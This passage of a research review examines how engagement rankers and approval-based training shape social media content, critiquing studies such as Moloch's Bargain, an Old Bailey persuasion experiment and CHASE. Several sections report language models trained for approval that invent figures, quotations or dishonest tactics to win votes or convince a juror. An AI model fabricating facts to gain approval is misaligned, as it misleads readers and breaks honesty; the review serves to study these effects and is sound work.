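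Larooij and Törnberg grow a new network in each condition, so their chronological version represents a platform that has never ranked by engagement. But Guess and colleagues removed the ranker for people who had used it for years. The results on X suggest that removing a ranker is a different treatment from never having one. A simulation could test this by ranking posts by engagement until the network settles, then switching to a chronological feed.

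### A simulation fitted to real retweets

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated a platform-wide switch to a chronological feed. They simulated users with a six-parameter statistical model instead of language models. The model estimates which leading accounts, such as news outlets and politicians, a person sees and retweets. They fitted it month by month to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022.

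With a chronological feed for everyone, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user per month, although it rose in about a third of simulated runs. The average fall is in the same direction as in the experiments on people. Attention also spread over more accounts, and segregation fell in every run. Modularity, the study's measure of segregation, fell by 0.11 on average. It is high when the leading accounts form groups whose members share many followers with each other but few with accounts in other groups.

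This conflicts with Larooij and Törnberg's result for segregation, but the two studies define a chronological feed differently. Larooij and Törnberg's feed includes strangers' posts, while users in the model by Pisani and colleagues see only posts from accounts they retweeted in the previous month. That model can also remove links between users and leading accounts but can't add new ones. It therefore leaves out the way a ranker leads people to follow new accounts, which seems to have mattered most on X.

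Pisani and colleagues argue that experiments on individuals miss the fall in segregation because segregation is a property of the whole network. This is a fair point about what such experiments can measure, but it also means that nobody has checked the predicted fall against a real platform. The model reproduces real differences in segregation between months moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, but this doesn't show that it would correctly predict the effect of a feed it has no data on.

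### Changing some feeds or all of them

An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can show how readers respond, but it gives authors almost no reason to write differently. For an author whose posts the new ranker demotes, the loss is roughly:

Share of exposures lost = share of readers with the new ranker × reduction for each of them

Suppose the ranker cuts exposure to hostile posts by 91%, as in the experiment on X. If one in 10,000 of an author's readers has the extension, the author loses less than 0.01% of all exposures and won't notice. If 1% of readers have it, the loss is 0.9%, which would still be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between posts. If everyone has the new ranker, the author loses 91% and has a strong reason to change style or leave.

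Readers affect one another too. If a new ranker makes some people less likely to repost hostile content, their followers see less of it, including followers in the control group. This spillover makes the two groups more alike, so the experiment tends to understate the effect. When only a few thousand scattered users take part, the spillover and any benefit from it are tiny. The experiment then estimates what happens to one reader when nearly everyone else's feed stays the same.

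*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts a larger reduction in polarisation if a platform adopts such a ranker for everyone, partly because creators would have an incentive to post more constructive content. That could happen, but creators might also learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. The researchers had planned to reward nuance as well, but dropped this after finding that the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had adopted that reward, creators would soon have learned to write longer comments. They could also exploit the reward for personal stories by putting an anecdote before an attack.

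A simulation can represent this process by giving every agent the new ranker and letting authors adapt to it. The simulations closest to these field experiments don't let authors adapt. Törnberg and colleagues leave such authors out, and Pisani and colleagues take the number of posts from each leading account as given. Their platform-wide results therefore include changes in what readers see and share, but not in what authors choose to write.

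Pisani and colleagues varied how many users got the chronological feed. Segregation fell in 86% of runs when 10% of users had it, and in every run when all users did. The same approach could connect simulations to field experiments. Researchers could first change the feeds of 1% of simulated readers and check whether those readers respond as people did on X. If they do, the researchers could extend the ranker to everyone, once with fixed authors and once with authors who adapt. The difference between those two runs would estimate the effect of authors adapting, which the field experiment could not include. Researchers would also need to check how the simulated authors adapt, perhaps against what creators posted before and after a platform changed its ranking for all users.

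## What do harmful-optimisation experiments find without a ranker?

Most experiments in which authors adapt to an audience have no ranker. A language model writes messages and trains on the ones that simulated readers prefer. After training, its messages usually get more approval and often contain more invented facts, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

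### Two posts and twenty readers

In the social media task, a fairly small open model (Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B) writes two posts about a news article. Its instructions are to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o mini then simulates 20 readers with personas based on film characters. Each reader picks the post they would like, and the majority's choice wins.

El and Zou compare two ways of training on these votes. In rejection fine-tuning, the program discards the losing post and trains the author to make the winning one more likely:

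Loss = −average of ln p(winning post | article)

Here p is the probability that the model, given the article, writes exactly that post. It is the product of the probabilities of the post's successive words. Suppose a winning post has 40 words and the model gave each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 40 × 0.693 = 27.7. If training raises each probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 20.4. The loss weights every word of the winning post equally, so if a post won because of its lively opening but also contained a wrong death toll, training makes both more likely.

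The other method, text feedback, keeps this loss and also trains the author model to predict what each reader wrote about the two posts before choosing. The model can therefore also learn from readers' reasons, including their complaints about the losing post.

After training, the same kind of reader chooses between posts by the trained and untrained versions of each model. A 50% win rate would mean training made no difference.

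| Author model | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with disinformation | Posts with harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

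In the paper's headline result, Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5% in engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. Llama also became more popular with the readers, but disinformation in its posts fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the method.

Harmful encouragement rose in both models, but the numbers are so small that chance could easily explain either increase. The reported rates fit a test set of 1,024 posts, in which case Llama's rise from 0.98% to 1.37% would be from 10 posts to 14. Qwen's three untrained runs ranged from 1.37% to 1.95%, and its three runs with text feedback ranged from 1.76% to 1.96%.

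The abstract's figures for the other two tasks combine results from different runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain in vote share came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen.

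### How solid is the rise in disinformation?

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they live in a city. Qwen with text feedback again produced disinformation in 4.79% of its posts, but the increase over the untrained model was 77% instead of 189%, because the untrained model's rate was 2.70% instead of 1.66%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, and its prompt doesn't mention one, so the two baselines should have been about the same. They differ by roughly ten times the standard deviation of 0.1 points that the paper reports for the original baseline. It is safer to say that text feedback took Qwen from around 2% to almost 5%.

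Llama's improvement is fragile for the same reason. With the second audience, its rate barely changed, from 5.86% untrained to 5.66% after text feedback. The results for harmful encouragement didn't hold up either, as harmful encouragement fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

With both audiences, text feedback left both models at around 5% disinformation, which was a rise for Qwen and a fall for Llama. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if training pulled both models towards a style that GPT-4o mini likes, with a certain number of figures in it, rather than towards falsehood. El and Zou acknowledge that the readers may favour their own style. When GPT-4o mini was also the author and the readers had film personas, text feedback didn't raise its win rate for posts (49.0%). Its sales pitches still improved by about 6 points, so matching the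 readers' style can't be the whole explanation.

The measure of disinformation is also narrow. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked only whether each post introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the prompt. This counts a post that changes a number slightly but misses one that invents a quotation or blames the wrong group. The paper's example is a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no death toll, the model with rejection fine-tuning gave the correct one, and the model with text feedback wrote that 80 had died.

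This example suggests that part of the rise may come from training the model to use more numbers. More posts would then contain a wrong number, even if each number were no more likely to be wrong than before. Comparing the share of numbers that are wrong before and after training would show whether this is happening.

To check the detector, El and Zou annotated 20 posts by hand for each type of harm. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 posts for disinformation and 16 for harmful encouragement. The paper describes the four disagreements on harmful encouragement as harmful posts that GPT-4o missed. However, the sample had ten positive and ten negative posts, presumably chosen by GPT-4o's labels, since nobody had annotated them yet. If so, the four disagreements were false alarms, and 40% of the posts GPT-4o flagged were harmless.

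Invented numbers also can't explain most of the gain in popularity. Even if every one of Qwen's posts with an invented number won its vote, those posts make up only 4.79% of the total, so the others would still need to win 55.4% of the time to produce the overall win rate of 57.5%. At least 5.4 of the 7.5 points above 50% would therefore remain without them. In this task, little of the model's success seems to come from the harm that the detector measures, although the paper describes its result as competitive success "achieved at the cost of alignment".

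### What the set-up leaves out

The posts compete for approval, but every reader sees both, so the winner gets no more exposure than the loser. There is no follow network, and one reader's like doesn't affect what another reader sees, so a post can't benefit from early success as it could on a platform with a ranker.

Readers also have to like one of the two posts. They can't scroll past, reply angrily or block the author, so each pair gets 20 likes even if both posts are dull. The "engagement boost" is therefore a larger share of a fixed number of likes, and it doesn't show that the trained model would get more likes in total.

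Majority voting exaggerates small preferences. If each of 20 independent readers has a 55% chance of preferring a post, that post wins the vote about 67% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss. GPT-4o mini plays all the readers, so they aren't really independent, and a slight bias in that one model could strongly influence what the author learns.

The readers' prompt gives them no way to check a post against the article, so an author isn't penalised for inventing a death toll. On a real platform, somebody might point out that the figure is false, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrication. They suggest training on real users' feedback as future work.

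The competition is also milder than the title suggests. During training, two drafts by the same author compete with each other. The experiment doesn't include rival authors who respond to each other's tactics over many rounds, so it doesn't test whether competition produces a race to the bottom.

### Similar results elsewhere

No independent team seems to have repeated the social media task. The closest parallel is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor's reward is mainly the rise in the juror's stated probability of a conviction. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are much easier to identify than in open-ended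 debate.

The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a juror's probability of conviction from a starting point of 10% by an average of 49 points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. Invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. This effect is far larger than in *Moloch's Bargain*, perhaps because the training was more intensive and the juror was hard to convince. At the end of training, 73% of cases with a neutral juror contained an invented claim, compared with nearly all cases with the juror who started at 10%.

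Wei and colleagues also compared tactics across 8,800 trials. After adjusting for the case and the prompt, the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief included false information and misrepresentation, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training can favour whichever are easiest to find.

Penalising each dishonest or coercive tactic more than halved their number, but persuasion then improved by only about a quarter. Unlike in the social media task, honesty seems to have substantially limited the gain in persuasion. Teaching the prosecutor to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many bad tactics.

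In this experiment, the same model plays the juror and identifies the invented claims, which is a weakness. The experiment also has no second author and no feed, so it supports the general idea that training for approval encourages fabrication but provides little evidence about social media.

There is less evidence from real audiences. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou writes its push notifications. The team sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and trained a model to predict which would get more clicks. Clicks were very sensitive to celebrities' names and specific numbers. The team explored training the writing model directly on the predicted clicks, but warn that this can amplify such preferences until the notifications contain invented facts. Kuaishou therefore uses the click model only to choose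 among finished drafts.

Bie and colleagues describe almost the same failure as the one in Quetta, with a reward that came from people's clicks, though they give no figures for how often it happened. The findings of *Moloch's Bargain* therefore can't be dismissed as purely a quirk of simulated readers.

### Do simulated readers choose what real readers choose?

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises *Moloch's Bargain* for using a small number of personas in place of a large human audience. El and Zou ran one test with people, which covered sales pitches but not posts. The participants compared pitches for 49 products, and 520 of their 925 choices (56.2%) favoured the trained model, close to the 55.9% it received from simulated customers. This is encouraging, but the participants only said which description would make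 them more likely to buy, and people's clicks and purchases can differ from their stated preferences.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked language models to pick which of two headlines had the higher click rate. They selected 2,892 pairs with clearly different click rates from the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so a difference in clicks within a test reflects the headline and not the article or the time of day.

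| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks from earlier tests | 86.5% |

A model that is right 53.7% of the time is no better than one that follows the real audience in 7.4% of cases and guesses at random in the rest. The equivalent share is 44% for Opus and 73% for the trained model. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% accuracy after training on clicks, so size was not the main obstacle.

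The errors were also systematic. Headlines with question marks got fewer clicks than their rivals, but the untrained Qwen model preferred them. An author trained on its choices would learn to use question marks and would probably lose readers. A larger panel of simulated readers may not help either. According to Jung and An, *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) found that a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single generic reader did.

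These results don't show how accurate the readers in *Moloch's Bargain* are, because Jung and An didn't test GPT-4o mini with film personas, and clicking on a headline is different from liking a post. Their experiment on short videos is closer because it measured likes. Using titles alone, Claude Sonnet correctly predicted which of two videos got more likes per view 60.6% of the time, and a Qwen model trained on likes was right 71.8% of the time. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues on pairs of tweets from the same brand, where GPT-4o was right 60–62% of the time and a smaller model trained on likes 76–81%. Simulated readers can therefore probably predict what people like, but only weakly.

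Better personas might help in some cases. Sonnet predicted news clicks about as well as the trained model once both had the reader's actual reading history, but a film character's biography provides nothing comparable. Neither model predicted how long people watch a video much better than chance.

Simulated readers' willingness to share a false post may depend too much on whether they believe it. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) gave language models the profiles of people who had answered surveys about false claims. The rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.34 to 0.61 among the people, depending on the survey, and 0.74 to 0.96 among the simulated respondents. People sometimes share a story they doubt because it is funny or suits their side. Simulated readers may therefore reward outrageous falsehoods too little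 and plausible ones, such as a slightly wrong number, too much.

Simulated and real audiences may agree, at least about numbers. Jung and An cite an analysis of the Upworthy archive by Peters and colleagues in which numerals raised the click rate by 5.2%, which fits what happened at Kuaishou. This shows that an author has a reason to include numbers and may invent one when the article has none, but not that readers prefer wrong numbers.

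A good next experiment would repeat the social media task with a model trained on real likes in place of the 20 readers. If Qwen's disinformation rose again, GPT-4o mini's preferences could no longer fully explain the increase. Researchers would still need to show the resulting posts to people, because Qwen could also learn to exploit the new model's mistakes.

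## Does adding a ranker make those findings more or less alarming?

A ranker that rewards engagement makes the findings more alarming if harmful posts get more reactions per view than harmless ones, because it can turn a small advantage into a large one. If harmful posts have no such advantage, or the ranker rewards something they lack, it makes the findings less alarming. In the two experiments closest to this question, writing for a ranker did little damage to the quality of the texts, but neither ranker rewarded engagement.

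### Exposure times response rate

The engagement a post collects is the product of two numbers:

Success = exposures × response rate

In the experiment by El and Zou, every reader saw both posts, so one could be more successful than the other only through its response rate, the share of exposures that lead to a reaction. A ranker also changes how many exposures each post gets.

The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the effect of selection on the average of any trait. Here, the trait is harm:

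Change in average harm = Cov(success, harm) / mean success

The covariance, Cov, is positive if more harmful posts tend to be more successful, negative if they tend to be less successful, and zero if harm and success are unrelated. This version assumes that authors copy posts unchanged and in proportion to their success. The full equation has a second term for changes during copying.

In an invented example, a platform has one accurate post, which 10% of viewers engage with, and one fabricated post, which 11% engage with. Harm is 0 for the accurate post and 1 for the fabricated one, so average harm starts at 0.5. If each post gets 1,000 exposures, they collect 100 and 110 reactions, a mean of 105, and the covariance between harm and reactions is 2.5. If authors then copy posts in proportion to engagement, average harm rises by 2.5/105, or about 0.024, and about 52% of the next posts will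 be fabricated, matching the fabricated post's share of engagement.

Now suppose a ranker gives one of the two posts five times as many exposures as the other.

| Post that gets five times the exposure | Fabricated post's share of exposures | Its share of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (equal exposure) | 50% | 52% |
| The more engaging one | 83% | 85% |
| The accurate one | 17% | 18% |
| One picked at random, over many pairs | 50% | 52% |

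A factor of five is mild. When Morini and colleagues ranked posts by reactions in their simulation, fewer than 2% of posts reached anyone.

In every row of the table, half of the posts are fabricated. At first, the ranker changes only how much fabricated content people see. If authors respond to what succeeds, the amount they write changes later. El and Zou measured what their models wrote, and found that after text feedback, about 5% of Qwen's posts contained invented figures. If a ranker gave those posts five times the exposure of the others, they would account for 20% of what people see. If it gave them a fifth of the others' exposure, they would account for 1%.

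A large change in what people see can also have little effect on how they feel. In the field experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, removing 91% of exposures to hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100.

### How well can a ranker spot a small advantage?

The 85% in the table is for a ranker that already has accurate data on which post is more engaging. In practice, a ranker has to collect that data first. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulator that gives each new video about 100 test views and promotes those that do well to a stage with about 500 views.

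Suppose a platform tests the two invented posts in a similar way, then gives the leader five times the exposure. With 100 test viewers each, the posts would get 11 and 10 reactions on average, so which one leads will often be due to chance.

| Test viewers per post | Chance that the fabricated post leads | Its share of later engagement, over many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 70% |
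| 10,000 | 99% | 84% |

Noise therefore gives some protection against small advantages, but the protection weakens as the platform grows. A predictive ranker like X's may not need many test viewers for each post, because it can learn from reactions to millions of similar posts. If posts with a precise death toll get slightly more reactions, the ranker can promote the next such post before anybody has seen it. A simulation with a few hundred agents and a ranker that counts likes will probably understate this risk.

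Early success also reinforces itself, because a post that leads gets more exposures and so more reactions. This feedback helps an accurate post that starts well as much as a fabricated one. Although people often cite it as a reason for alarm, it increases harm only to the extent that harmful posts take the lead more often.

Showing some posts at random helps only modestly. *POSIM* reserves 20% of the slots in each feed for random posts. If the platform in the example split a fifth of all exposures equally and the ranker controlled the rest, the fabricated post's share of engagement would fall from 85% to 78%.

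The effect of noise also depends on how authors learn. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning keeps the winning post and discards the loser, whatever the margin. With 1,000 exposures each, the fabricated post wins about 77% of the time, so the author learns to fabricate. If one post, chosen at random, gets five times the exposure of the other, it almost always wins. The fabricated post then wins half the time, and the pressure to fabricate disappears. An author that learned in proportion to engagement would still face the original pressure on average, but the outcome of each round would be much less predictable.

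Simulated readers who overreact to rank could make the problem look worse than it is. Chan and colleagues' experiment with people implies that a post at the top gets roughly 1.5 times the engagement of one in sixth to tenth place. For Li and colleagues' agents, the ratio between the top three positions and the rest was 29. If the fabricated post always ranked higher, it would get 62% of the engagement under the first ratio and 97% under the second. The true figure for people with a long feed is probably in between.

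### Does harm attract engagement?

A ranker that rewards engagement amplifies whatever is engaging, so whether posts with disinformation get more or less engagement matters more than how strong the ranker is. El and Zou's results don't show which is generally true. Both of their models became more popular, but disinformation rose in Qwen's posts and fell in Llama's. If audience preferences caused the fall, a ranker that rewards engagement would reduce disinformation in Llama's posts even further.

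Their main results also compare models rather than posts. They show that a trained model wins more often and that its rate of invented figures has changed, but not whether its posts with invented figures beat its other posts. The votes and disinformation labels for individual posts should be enough to calculate this.

On real platforms, the link between distortion and engagement appears to be positive but modest. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) compares Weibo influencers' posts that a detection system flagged for distortion with other posts from the same accounts. After adjustment for length, the flagged posts received about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes. The system's labels agreed well with human annotators' for one kind of distortion but hardly at all for another.

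These are also total counts, which depend on both how many people saw a post and how likely each viewer was to respond. Viewers may have been 22% more likely to like a distorted post, or they may have been no more likely to like it but Weibo's ranker showed it to 22% more people. In the second case, the 22% is the ranker's effect, so a researcher who treated it as a response rate and then added a ranker to the simulation would count the same amplification twice.

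The link between toxicity and engagement can also reverse depending on which posts one compares. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network whose users, called Chirpers, are all language models. Toxic Chirpers received slightly more engagement than non-toxic ones. But 80% of the toxic Chirpers received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic posts.

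On this network, an author that learns from its own record would mostly learn to be less toxic, while one that copies the most successful accounts would learn to be more toxic. The 20% matter most under a strong ranker, because a few extremely successful toxic posts could then make up most of what other authors see and imitate.

### Do authors learn what the ranker likes?

There is fairly good evidence that people adjust their content to resemble what has already done well. Chan and colleagues cite research by Gurjar and colleagues in which social media users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their content more like the posts that had drawn the attention. In search, *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a well-documented habit of "mimicking the winner", in which lower-ranked authors copy features of the top documents. Researchers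 have observed it in competitions among people, among language models and between the two.

The evidence for AI agents outside the laboratory is weaker. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents on Moltbook and reports that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their later posts matched their stated personas less well. But agents whose most upvoted post came early had more time left to post. The match with personas also declined steadily over agents' first seven days, so posts after any event would tend to match less well than posts before it. A better test would compare agents that received many upvotes with similar agents that posted at the same time and received few.

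### Twenty rounds of writing for a ranker

In CHASE, the August 2026 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a language model rewrites web documents to resemble the top-ranked ones. The experiment used 20 queries in each subject area and 5 to 10 documents per query. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked each query's documents five times, with the documents shuffled each time, and the program averaged the ranks. This reduces the kind of position bias that may have affected Li and colleagues' agents.

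In each round, GPT-5.4-mini had about a 29% chance of rewriting any document outside the top tenth, so a document that never reached the top tenth would average almost six rewrites over 20 rounds. The five features it copied could include word count, number of paragraphs or density of citations. Its instructions were to preserve all factual claims and invent nothing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. In the table, quality is the mean of these ratings, and alignment is the rank correlation between quality and resemblance to the winners. The last column covers the three areas that had control runs with randomly chosen features.

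| Subject area | Quality, start to end | Alignment, start to end | Change in alignment | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 to 3.62 | 0.110 to 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Video games | 2.27 to 2.23 | 0.129 to 0.062 | −0.067 | |
| Books | 3.02 to 2.84 | 0.022 to 0.004 | −0.018 | |
| Web | 2.91 to 2.83 | 0.202 to 0.095 | −0.107 | |
| News | 2.20 to 2.19 | 0.164 to 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |
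| Debate | 3.03 to 3.03 | 0.104 to 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |

Average quality fell by only 0.03 points across the six areas. Documents that resembled the winners were only slightly better than others at the start, and this link weakened as the experiment went on. The ranker therefore gave authors less reason to improve quality, but the link didn't clearly reverse in any area, so the ranker didn't give them a reason to make documents worse.

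Even the weakening is less certain than it looks in the table. Alignment for news was above its starting value after 15 rounds, at 0.191, then dropped to 0.060 by round 20, so an experiment that stopped five rounds earlier would have found a rise. In a separate check on debate documents, Gao and colleagues changed only how the program decides which documents to rewrite. Alignment in those runs started at 0.050 instead of 0.104, before any rewriting. Differences of this size can therefore arise without any adaptation, and the average decline was only 0.068.

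The comparison with random targets has a similar problem. In the debate runs, alignment in the control started at 0.009, so it had little room to fall. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that pursuing rank weakened alignment.

Documents hardly became more alike, although this was another expected effect. Similarity between documents for the same query rose by at most 0.014 in five areas and fell slightly in retail. Copying five measurable features may not be enough to make texts converge.

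### Harm that enters through rewriting

CHASE also illustrates the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes that happen during copying. Gao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check 3,472 rewrites for invented facts and for lost citations or quotations. It found invented facts in 3.4% of them, and 93% passed every check.

The rewriter's instructions may explain some of these inventions. When winning documents contained more quotations, the prompt included an instruction to add quotations from experts or sources, and it handled references similarly. If the document being rewritten contains no suitable quotation or source, the model can't comply without making something up, which the same prompt forbids.

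Gao and colleagues argue that invented claims did not build up, because the share of rewrites passing the checks rose from 90.3% in the earliest audited round to 96.4% by round 15. But the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so a rewrite that keeps a false claim from the previous version still passes. If each rewrite has the same independent 3.4% chance of adding an invented claim, a document that goes through nearly six rewrites has about an 18% chance of gaining at least one. Comparing the final documents with the originals would show how many invented claims survive.

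This kind of harm requires only that authors keep rewriting, even if the ranker doesn't rank false content higher. A ranker encourages rewriting because authors whose content ranks low have a reason to try again.

CHASE supports neither strong alarm nor complacency about social media, because its ranker was prompted to favor relevant, helpful or recommendable documents and had no engagement data. Average quality also counts first-place and last-place documents equally, so it measures the quality of what authors write; measuring what readers see would require weighting quality by exposure. Gao and colleagues do show that rank affects visibility. When the ranking model wrote an answer based on the documents, those it cited ranked above those it didn't in about 85% of comparisons.

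### What theory predicts when creators chase engagement

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, fill part of this gap with a mathematical model of creators who compete under a ranker that rewards engagement. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as sensational headlines. Viewers like quality and dislike tricks, but both raise engagement. In one simple version, with identical viewers:

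Viewer's benefit = 1 + quality − tricks

Engagement = quality + tricks

Creator's payoff = chance of being shown − quality − γ × tricks

Here γ, the cost of tricks relative to quality, is below 1, so tricks gain engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The ranker never shows a viewer a post with a negative benefit, because the viewer would not consume it.

If tricks take no effort (γ = 0), a creator who invests 0.4 in quality can add tricks up to 1.4 before viewers leave, for a total engagement of 1.8. A rival who invests 0.5 can add tricks up to 1.5 and wins with a total of 2.0. Competition therefore raises quality, but creators add more tricks with every improvement, so the best posts in this model also have the most clickbait.

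The table gives the average outcome for two creators, calculated from the model's equilibrium, in which neither creator can gain by changing strategy.

| Ranking objective | Quality seen | Tricks seen | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| None (random) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Viewers are worse off with the engagement ranker than with random recommendations, even though the posts are higher quality. A study that measured only quality would not show this. The quality measure in CHASE includes usefulness and accuracy, so it should detect some tricks, but probably not all.

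Making tricks take more effort can lower quality. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will put in more than 1 unit of effort. If tricks take no effort, a creator can put the whole unit into quality. If γ is 0.5, a creator who puts in the full unit and keeps viewers from leaving can reach a quality of only a third, because the tricks use up the rest. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula could raise the quality people consume, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But when viewers are identical and tricks take no effort, viewers still get zero benefit.

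The pessimistic results don't hold in every version of the model. When viewers differ in how much they tolerate tricks, an engagement ranker can leave them better off than random recommendations would in some cases and worse off in others. When there are many types of viewer and they differ enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because creators who each target a narrow group have little reason to invest in quality. A platform that cares only about advertising revenue might then prefer a quality ranker. But when viewers are identical, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

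Immorlica and colleagues tested their prediction that tricks and quality go together, using survey data in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their feeds. They treated anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, and the researchers read this as support for their prediction. But likes also measure engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger itself attracted likes, or if X's ranker gave angry tweets more exposure.

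The model also assumes that viewers notice tricks and leave when there are too many. This is reasonable for a misleading headline, which disappoints anyone who reads the article, but much less so for a wrong death toll, which most readers will never check. If readers can't detect a fabrication, nothing in the model limits it, so the model may understate the danger in the case that El and Zou studied.

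### Can a ranker reward accuracy instead?

The strongest reason for less alarm is that the platform controls exposure and can use it to reward creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a theory in which a platform uses viewers' attention to reward quality. The best policy can include showing a post to some people even though it isn't worth their time, because their attention motivates the creator to make something better for everyone else. The theory assumes that the platform can commit to a rule and that creators deliver the quality the platform asks for.

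To reward accuracy, a platform would first have to recognise it, though the invented example suggests that it needn't be very good at this. If the ranker identifies the accurate post 70% of the time and gives the post it picks five times the exposure of the other, fabricated posts get 39% of the engagement over many pairs, compared with 52% under equal exposure.

But that 70% would probably not last. Authors would learn which features raise a post's ranking, such as references and quotations, and would begin adding them to fabricated posts. The ranker would then need retraining on fresh judgements of what is true, much as the retraining loops with simulated users needed real data to keep them from drifting. Ranking posts by accuracy is therefore likely to quickly reduce how much fabrication people see, while its effect on what authors write depends on how hard accuracy is to fake.

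### Training authors on a ranker's choices

The closest experiment to training authors under different rankers is about search. In *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), language models competed to rank first for a query. The models were shown only the order of the documents and revised their own for 30 rounds. The researchers then trained a model to prefer each round's highest-ranked documents to its lowest-ranked ones.

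The best of the trained authors, based on a small Mistral model, finished first in 60% of rounds against four untrained authors based on other models, compared with 20% by chance. When the training documents came from a model rewriting alone instead of competing, the author finished first in 29% of rounds. It therefore gained more from practice against rivals than from learning in isolation what the ranker favors. The simulated authors in El and Zou's study never had such practice, so the results may understate the effect of competition.

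In this case, though, training for rank did not make authors less faithful to their source. A classifier measured what share of a document's sentences followed from the original. The trained author scored higher than the untrained one in most rounds, and both stayed above 50% for the first four rounds. A sentence that doesn't follow from the original may still be true, so the score doesn't measure falsehood. The result shows that selection for success can favour staying close to the source when the ranker rewards relevance and the source is highly relevant.

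Mordo and colleagues also swapped the ranker after training. An author trained on the Contriever ranker still won 44–58% of rounds under three others, while one trained on E5 won only 27–29% under rankers it had not trained on. Some habits learned under one ranker therefore carry over to another, so content written for engagement ranking may keep appearing after a platform drops it. However, all four rankers measured how well a text matches a query, so the swap did not test a ranker that rewards something else.

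Other studies each include part of the design. *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) gives agents a reward that can include likes minus dislikes, but every agent sees every public post, so exposure is equal. Huang and colleagues include a trainable recommender in a social network, but they train their agents to imitate real users, not to win engagement. In the short-video simulator, some creators follow a campaign plan written by GPT-4. Its creator experiment varies how many do so and how creators can earn money, but not the ranker. Mordo and colleagues also cite work by Ye and colleagues in which a trained agent strategically uploads items to a recommender.

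None of these studies trains authors to win engagement on a social platform, changes the ranking objective during training, and measures harm. An experiment that did all three would answer the question much more directly than combining their results does.

### An experiment with a swappable ranker

El and Zou's two models could write the posts, using the same news articles, which would make invented facts easier to detect. The platform could be an existing simulator with interchangeable rankers, such as the one in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. Readers should be able to ignore a post, and the program should set how far down the feed each reader looks.

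Separate copies of each author would train under four rankers that hand out the same total number of exposures:

- Equal exposure, as in El and Zou's experiment.
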